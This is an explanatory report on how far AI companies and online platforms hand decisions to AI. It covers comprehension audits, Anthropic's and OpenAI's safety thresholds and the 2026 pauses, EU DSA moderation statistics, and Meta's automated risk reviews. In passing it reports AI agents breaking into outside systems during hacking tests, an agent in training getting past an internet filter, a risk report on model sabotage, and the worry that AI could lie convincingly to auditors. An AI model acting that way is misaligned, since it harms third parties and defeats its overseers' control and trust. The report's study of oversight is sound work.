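Human review fell most sharply for bulk accounts, which the study defines as those with 300 or more accepted changes in any one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Much of that drop came from projects that joined the sample later. In projects active throughout, the rate was still 44% in June. The data support the claim that human review is declining, but they don't show whether the people who wrote the code understood it. They also come from public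 projects, while the proposal concerns private companies, where the evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Whether the examiners would get it right

No company has tried a comprehension audit, and the authors accept that their grading criteria are immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months, with no binding consequences for the company. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to onboard the auditors and give them access. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised outside evaluators similar access.

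The grades depend on the auditors' judgement of which gaps are "significant" and which parts are "important". If auditors wrongly failed one sound contribution in 20, a round of 17 audits would have a 58% chance of stopping work that people understood. To test consistency, two auditors in the pilot would grade each topic separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. But two auditors who each failed 5% of topics at random would also agree about 90% of the time, because nearly all topics would pass. The pilot would need a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

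An audit might also find no gaps in what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could then tell whether the staff understood everything or the auditors had missed the gaps. One way to find out would be to include in the audit a few people who had deliberately accepted AI's work without reading it, and see whether they failed.

Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. An internal auditor could be pressured not to delay a release, and an external one may depend on the company for income or access to data. To protect against this, the authors prefer a legal requirement for external audits by a firm that the company doesn't choose. They admit that few such firms have the necessary expertise, and that most of those rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

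Teams could also cheat. In two early trials of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% and then about 25% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating would be harder in a live conversation with unpredictable follow-up questions than in an online quiz, and auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating.

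A harder problem is that people can explain decisions they didn't make. Most of the analysts whom Herdağdelen and colleagues studied repeated their AI agent's arguments, but they might well have passed an oral examination. Comprehension audits can detect work that nobody understands, but they are much less likely to detect AI choosing among options that people understand equally well.

### Understanding the parts but not the whole

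A team can pass with a different expert answering each question, so its members could together understand every part while none understands how the parts work together. Bodkin and colleagues defend the collective standard by arguing that AI research is too collaborative for one person to answer for everything. They also require deep understanding of the architecture, including how its components interact, so the audit partly covers this risk within a single contribution.

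The audit covers much less of what happens between contributions. In the fictional case of the unfinished test runs, the teams that receive the winning variants might understand their own work thoroughly and pass their audits without knowing how the program picks winners. Twenty contributions can interact in 190 pairs, and any of those interactions may contain a fault. Since a contribution can be any size, auditors could choose a larger unit, such as a whole training run. But a 90-minute meeting would then have to cover far more, and the answers would probably be shallower.

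### If the standard becomes impossible to meet

As AI improves, its work may become too complex for anyone to explain. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses rating algorithms by the minimum intelligence needed to understand them, and argues that some could be beyond even the smartest human. It adds that an advanced AI could fit its explanations to a listener's limitations, and could tell very believable lies. Staff may have learned about the work from an AI, and auditors may use AI to prepare, so staff could pass an audit because both groups relied on the same false explanation.

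Bodkin and colleagues reply that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. They also don't expect staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, or to understand deep learning (the technique behind current AI models) better than the industry generally does. That keeps the standard achievable today, but it makes part of the standard depend on how much the industry understands. If researchers everywhere come to understand less, auditors will expect less of staff, and teams could keep passing.

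Others would let AI check AI. Some researchers already aim to automate AI research without human inspection, though even they regard doing so safely as an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until somebody can make a strong, evidence-based case that a system is safe without it. Lin and colleagues also argue that better AI does not make human understanding unnecessary, because people who rarely see a failure get out of practice.

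If a role has become impossible to perform, Lin and colleagues want institutions to reduce the automation, change the human role (by adding a second reviewer, for example), or move the responsibility to a team that has the necessary understanding. Until one of these works, a company with comprehension audits would have to keep the affected releases paused while its competitors carried on, and would be tempted to make the examination easier. Bodkin and colleagues expect that pressure and think the strongest protection would be an external mandate holding all competitors to the same standard.

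## AI companies' safety thresholds and what happened when they were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that lists potentially dangerous capabilities and commits the company to certain steps once a model has them. These thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, or how fast models are improving. They don't measure how many decisions the company has handed to AI, so AI could take over most of a company's research decisions without reaching a threshold for pace, as long as the research went no faster than before. The companies set these thresholds themselves, under the same competitive pressure that comprehension audits would face, and each company has now reached at least one.

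### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table shows how its rules on AI research have changed, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | Date | Rule on AI autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A model that can copy itself and adapt without help triggers stricter safeguards |
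| 2.0 | October 2024 | That ability now only prompts more testing, and a new threshold covers models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The new threshold becomes two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy and drops its unconditional promise to stop |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A doubled pace means faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers |
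| 3.4 | July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

Anthropic chose the 2023 threshold partly to have some limit in place while it learned more about the dangers. A year later, it decided that a model with those abilities at the level it first considered wouldn't need the stricter safeguards.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In May 2025, the company acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold concerning biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that it applied stricter safeguards to Claude 4 Opus as a "precautionary and provisional" step because it couldn't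 clearly rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready, and Anthropic released the model the same day.

The research threshold was harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer included the promise to stop. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research.

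Anthropic gave competition as its reason for withdrawing the promise. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It had hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that some of this had happened and some hadn't. Anthropic also writes that no developer had yet paused while its rivals continued, which means it withdrew the promise before ever having to pause alone.

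Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily think the policy was a binding promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change in advance, but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on and that companies and governments will find it harder to trust each other as a result. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls that Anthropic employees had almost always told him to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

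These accounts are compatible, since the text allowed revisions and some staff seem to have presented it as binding anyway. Anyone relying on a threshold should probably give more weight to the text, because a company that can revise its own threshold has the most reason to do so just before complying becomes burdensome.

### What counts as a doubled pace

In version 3.4, there are two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

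- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research.
- The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- AI's role in research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
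- If the trend continues, progress is likely to speed up even more.

Twice as fast means as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline pace. Progress multiplies, so the effect is larger than it sounds. If $g$ is the improvement in a normal year and $m$ is the pace compared with normal, then:

$$\text{improvement in one year} = g^{m}$$

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the equivalent increase in a year is 9², or 81-fold.

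This makes the test very sensitive to the estimated pace. METR estimated roughly double in October but said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. With the numbers in Anthropic's example, those rates would mean a 17-fold or 729-fold improvement in a year.

Anthropic added the exclusion in July 2026 for cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it back to normal, AI would account for half of the progress, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI). It acknowledges that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". The exclusion makes sense for measuring runaway progress but would be a mistake for measuring delegation, because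 the company in this example depends on AI just as much as one whose progress has doubled.

Another threshold in the policy relates more directly to delegation. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic gives no figure for how much reliance counts as heavy. But it promises that its regular risk reports will cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which ties a duty to how AI is used as well as to what it could do.

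### Anthropic reaches its threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a model) that the research threshold had not been met. Less than two months later it announced the opposite about the company as a whole, in a prospectus for investors ahead of its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions:

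| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain (system card) |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

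As Zinner notes, the last two statements can both be true because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic may have been very close to the threshold for months. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. This difference is well within the measurement uncertainty, so the figures alone couldn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR considered it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

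The policy refers to a pace that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company didn't have to wait for proof. This is sensible, because a benchmark can only reveal faster progress after the research behind it has finished, but a forecast is harder to check. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. According to Zinner, the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

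Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, the company's own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and systematically test how its models behave. It also plans to get better at finding ways around its safeguards, and to publish reports on all of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and compared the system's results with those from paying outsiders to find them.

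Whether Anthropic must delay a model depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
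| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and their precautions are weak or unknown | None |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the other rows and is the most likely situation in a close race. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, which leaves the decision with its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve the risk report.

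Anthropic has a firmer duty to get outside review. If it redacts important parts of a risk report covering a model above the threshold, an independent expert must see nearly everything and publish an opinion. But this duty depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and in November Anthropic had not named one. The policy doesn't make clear whether a determination about expected models is enough to trigger the duty.

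Anthropic was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control of how it develops its leading models, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build the next generation of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. By 19 November, Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

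Critics had expected something like this. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz wrote that flexibility is its fundamental design principle. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads the October prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company that tells investors this has a strong reason not to stop at the threshold.

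### OpenAI's levels and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as an excellent mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

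Progress at twice the normal speed would meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's Critical level requires five times. A company progressing three times as fast as before could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is simpler to apply because nobody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

OpenAI first reached a Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at that level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber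 tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Reaching the threshold therefore led OpenAI to restrict the release rather than halt it for long.

Incidents led to the broader pauses of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped some of its training of new models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier training for several weeks.

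On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to an incident, and no published measure of AI's role in research had reached a preset threshold.

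An incident such as a break-in is much harder to explain away than a metric such as a factor of 1.97, and it also creates pressure from customers, the press and governments. But an incident comes after at least some harm, and one may never happen if AI gradually takes over decisions without an obvious failure. A pause after an incident also has no agreed end unless somebody sets one. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to decide when that condition was met.

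### What researchers think of red lines

A red line is a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when crossed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers whether red lines would work for automated AI research. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, a year before the events above. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine came from universities.

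The researchers disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. Five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They suggested compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more information about models that companies use only internally. The second idea matters because 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding or research models for themselves.

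Even supporters of red lines saw practical problems. One participant thought getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Another warned that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A third expected any fixed threshold to seem foolish in hindsight. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for models that copy themselves is a fair example, since the company demoted it within about a year. Bodkin and colleagues quote another objection, that a precise red line stops corresponding to the danger behind it. Anthropic's later difficulty in defining a doubled pace fits that objection.

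One former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Somebody might want such a crude rule because it doesn't depend on a manager's good judgement during a race. Transparency, by contrast, gives people the information to decide but doesn't require anybody to act on it.

The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of those who agreed had already published on self-improving AI. According to the abstract, 20 of 25 participants consider automated research one of the most severe and urgent risks, while Bodkin and colleagues count 14 who worry about it, based on a chart from the same study that ranks how seriously participants take it. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the interviews for their charts, and only one member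 of the team developed the categories.

### Proposals to slow the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will accept evaluators but considers the other steps useless unless the whole industry takes part.

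Embedded evaluators address the problem of a company measuring itself. They can see unreleased models and internal records, and might notice an acceleration before the public could. But this access doesn't give them authority to decide when a threshold has been met. Although METR had access to Anthropic's unredacted risk report and thought the public version understated the acceleration, Anthropic still decided for itself when it had met the threshold. For evaluators to be part of a tripwire, a company would have to agree in advance to stop if they found that the threshold had been met.

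Bodkin and colleagues describe three more specific ways to limit the pace. Amodei suggests checkpoints based on what models can do. Lifland and co-authors (2026) propose capping the computing power companies use to make models more capable, and requiring a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

The delay is the closest of these to a limit on delegation, because it restricts when AI can take part in the work. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and has to wait six months before using each one for research. The best model available to its researchers would always be two generations behind the newest. If each generation makes research faster, the delay would weaken the feedback between better AI and faster research. People would also have longer to find faults in a model before it helped to build its successors. To check that the company had complied,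 they would need to know only when it finished each model and when it first used it for research, not how much AI had accelerated progress.

It wouldn't limit how much work the older models did, however, so a company could hand them every research decision and still comply. The company might also dispute which version counts as a new model, since developers often update the same one many times. The cap could be disputed in a similar way. Computing power is easy to count, but an experiment on how models reason could be safety research or an attempt to make them more capable, and a company near its cap would have a reason to call it safety research.

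The delay and the cap would both put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals accepted them too. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a credible pause needs agreement on what triggers it, what ends it and who rules on disputes. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change which company leads. Developers would also need a way to check on each other, which is harder than in arms control because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

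## Automated decisions by online platforms and the EU's public count

AI companies choose which figures about delegation to publish. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires online platforms in the European Union to report every decision to remove or restrict something a user has posted, and to say whether software made the decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes these reports in a database. The database covers hundreds of companies, and its share of automated decisions is close to a delegation share for content moderation.

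### How the count works

When a platform deletes a post, shows it to fewer people, stops payments for it or suspends the account behind it, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement gives the type of restriction, the facts behind the decision, and the law or contract term the platform relied on. Under Article 24(5), the platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to the Commission's database, which opened on 25 September 2023. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database covers services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, but not ordinary web hosting.

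The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the database's technical documentation, lists two compulsory fields on automation. One records whether software detected the content, and the other records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If a filter flags a video and an employee then decides to delete it, the platform should report automated detection and a decision that was not automated.

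The database covers only restrictions, so AI could take over every decision to let a post stay up without adding a statement to the database. Suppose software checks 1 million posts. It clears 990,000, removes 9,000 and passes 1,000 to employees, who remove them all. The platform would file 10,000 statements, 90% of them fully automated, although software alone had settled 99.9% of the cases. Platforms do delegate decisions to let posts stay up. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, said that Meta was using AI models to screen out some posts it was "highly confident" didn't break its rules, so that its reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

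### The latest figures

On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That is about 21 million restrictions a day, including about 9 million that were fully automated.

The 43% depends heavily on one company. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) found that Google Shopping filed 67.8% of the 1.49 billion statements from the first 100 days. According to Kieran Maynard, who analyses the data on his personal website, Google Shopping still files the large majority, almost all about product listings. If it files two-thirds of the statements and relabels all its decisions from partially to fully automated, the overall fully automated share rises by about 67 percentage points, even if nothing else changes.

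The headline figure also counts every statement equally, but the database records the type of restriction, so an analyst could weight decisions by their stakes.

Figures for individual platforms are more informative. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed between July and December 2025. The table compares figures for five of these platforms with those from the database's first 100 days.

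| Platform | Statements, July to December 2025 | How it labelled its decisions, late 2023 | How it labelled them, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.1 million | 99% partially automated | None fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 92% fully automated | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million | 98% partially automated | 99% partially automated |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | 93% partially automated | None fully automated |
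| X | 0.2 million | All not automated | Nearly all not automated |

TikTok and Facebook filed similar numbers of statements in late 2025. According to those statements, software alone made nearly all of TikTok's decisions and none of Facebook's.

Much of this difference may come from how the companies understand "partially automated". TikTok's fully automated decisions make up 24% of the statements from all eight platforms. Adding Pinterest's partially automated decisions raises the figure to 51%. Adding Facebook's and Instagram's would bring it close to 90%, if nearly all of those two platforms' decisions were still partially automated. The hypothetical insurer had the same problem with recommendations that its employees approved.

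### Conflicting reports from the same company

The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports summarising their moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest platforms. Since these reports describe the same activity as the database, outsiders can compare the two. Trujillo and colleagues did so for 2023 and found that most of the discrepancies between them concerned automation.

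Meta's reports stated that its automated systems made 94% of Facebook's removals of unpaid content between late April and September 2023, and 98% of Instagram's. Yet Meta labeled none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. The researchers suggest that it may have chosen "partially" because employees check the systems' accuracy. They disagree with that choice because no person takes part in the individual decisions. Under Meta's apparent interpretation, a company could automate every removal and still report that none were fully automated, as long as someone occasionally audited the system.

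TikTok's figures conflicted in the opposite direction. In its report for September 2023, 45% of removals were automatic, compared with 95% in its database statements for a partly overlapping period.

X was the most extreme case. In less than two months of 2023, it reported about 2 million actions against accounts, 74% of them automated. But it filed only 466,000 statements in the database's first 100 days. According to those statements, X used no automation and always acted on the day the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues call this very implausible. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X during the same period, partly over its content moderation.

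Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from a wider group of platforms, including shops and app stores. They also found inconsistencies, and concluded that the database could be open to manipulation because platforms report on themselves. They wanted other transparency measures alongside it and firm enforcement by the Commission.

Outsiders could find these conflicts only because the law makes every company report twice, in public. Nobody could run the same check on Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research that AI leads, because it comes from internal records.

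### What the new templates changed

In November 2024, the European Commission adopted a common template for transparency reports (*Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). Platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025 and published the first reports in early 2026. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the content categories and keywords in the reports now match those in the database, so researchers can compare the two at scale.

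The template standardised the format more than the substance. The Commission's list of changes to the database in July 2025 covered categories and keywords, but not the automation fields. In their 2026 audit, Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources' counts of restrictions that each platform had imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. These counts should be the same.

| Platform, July to December 2025 | In the database | In the transparency report |
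|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

Any share calculated from the database leaves out many decisions. X, for example, files statements only about illegal content, so its claim to use no automation covers roughly 1% of the restrictions it reports elsewhere.

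The database and a platform's own report can also have similar totals but differ on how many decisions were automated. For ads, YouTube reported 49.0 million restrictions in the database and 48.3 million in its transparency report, but the automated share was far higher in the report. The gap was 1.5 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, which is as large as the gap between 16% and 84%, for example.

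Some of the data also arrived late. Platforms must file statements "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. A review based on the previous month's share would have had to start from incomplete figures.

Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the three automation labels more precisely and to check reports automatically before publication. The definitions matter more for measuring delegation, because an automatic check would accept both TikTok's "fully" and Facebook's "partially" as valid entries. The current labels may also not capture real changes. Facebook's fully automated share was zero both before and after Meta said in May 2025 that it was relying more on AI to enforce its content rules.

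### Accurate systems that miss nearly everything

Heavy automation would be less worrying if the systems made few mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), Article 15 requires transparency reports to describe how platforms use automation, for what purposes and with what safeguards. The reports must also indicate how accurate the systems are, for which the new template has three measures. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches.

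| Self-reported, July to December 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |

YouTube's three figures look contradictory, but they fit together if few items break the rules. Suppose a system checks 1 million items, of which 10,800 break the rules. It flags 19, and 16 of those are real violations. Its precision is then about 84%, and it has missed 10,784 violations, which gives it a recall of 0.15%. Its accuracy is still 98.9%, because it correctly left nearly everything else alone. (YouTube may have measured recall in an unusual way, since it reported almost 100% for ads.)

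A rule requiring review of any system below 95% accuracy would cover TikTok's and Snapchat's systems but not YouTube's. Regulators would have to specify which errors count, because wrongly removed posts harm the people who wrote them, while missed violations harm other people.

The largest platforms must also break these figures down by language, because a system that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers, since the database doesn't contain the posts.

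### No level of automation triggers a review

The DSA doesn't set a share of automated decisions at which a platform, the Commission or a parliament must decide whether to allow more. The overall share could rise from 43% to 80% without the DSA requiring any of them to make that decision.

The law does set a threshold of this type for size. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU qualifies as a "very large online platform" and takes on stricter duties. But even users are hard to count. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Google, which owns YouTube, complains that the Commission hasn't given precise guidance on how to count users. The uncertainty doesn't affect YouTube's status, because its EU total is about ten times the threshold, but it could affect the status of a platform with 44 million users.

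A threshold for automation could also need a baseline, and the public data available to set one is shrinking. The Commission removes the daily files of statements from public download after 18 months but keeps them in its own archive. Its dashboard shows totals for the last five years. Under these rules, anyone measuring change since 2023 would already have to rely on totals or on copies researchers had saved, and the public totals for 2023 would disappear during 2028.

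### Complaints that software may not decide alone

The DSA comes closest to limiting delegation in its rule on complaints. If a user complains and the platform finds that the content didn't break the law or its terms, it must reverse its decision without undue delay. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text.

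This rule reserves a type of decision for people, however much of its other work the platform has automated. A platform can't avoid it by relabelling its removals as partially automated, as it could with a limit on the delegation share. But a person becomes involved only when somebody complains. If software wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 10 of the people who wrote them complain, the rule doesn't require anyone to review the other 990.

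The wording also leaves room for rubber-stamping. "Supervision" could mean that an employee reads each complaint, or that one manager oversees a system that handles thousands. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints a month and has 50 reviewers who each work 160 hours. They have just under five minutes per complaint. If automated removals and complaints both double but the staff doesn't grow, they have less than two and a half minutes. The platform would still comply with Article 20(6), which sets no minimum time.

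The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts after challenges over two years. At the volumes recorded in the database, that is probably less than 1% of all restrictions, but it can't serve as an error rate because many people never complain. The share of complaints that succeed would be a more useful lagging indicator. A sharp rise in that share for one platform's automated decisions would be a good reason to review the system, though the DSA wouldn't automatically trigger a review.

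### Meta's automated risk reviews

Companies can also delegate decisions that shape the platform itself. Before Meta changes Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it assesses whether the change could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. Until 2025, people made almost all of these assessments. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

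Previously, risk assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, immediately receives a decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

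Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be true if Meta regards many changes in these areas as routine. In that case, users' safety depends on who separates the routine changes from the risky ones, and the product teams do much of that sorting. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges these teams partly on how fast they launch products, which gives them a reason to hurry. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments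 had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. In Canada's federal government, by contrast, a system with a greater likely impact needs approval from someone more senior.

Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable to automation. She thought it could reduce duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, as long as people checked it.

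Meta named the 90% delegation share in advance, but as a goal rather than a limit. The share also counts every review equally. Suppose Meta assesses 1,000 changes a year, of which 20 could cause serious harm, and people review 100. The automated share is 90% whether the sorting that selects those 100 works perfectly, so that people see all 20 harmful changes, or works no better than chance, so that they see about two.

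In an internal post in March 2025, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the new approach to staff as "empowering product teams". NPR did not report who approved it. Meta has had to carry out privacy reviews since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, according to current and former employees, so an outside authority had a say in whether they took place. By the end of May, Meta had been expanding the automated process for about two months. An internal announcement said that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the EU.

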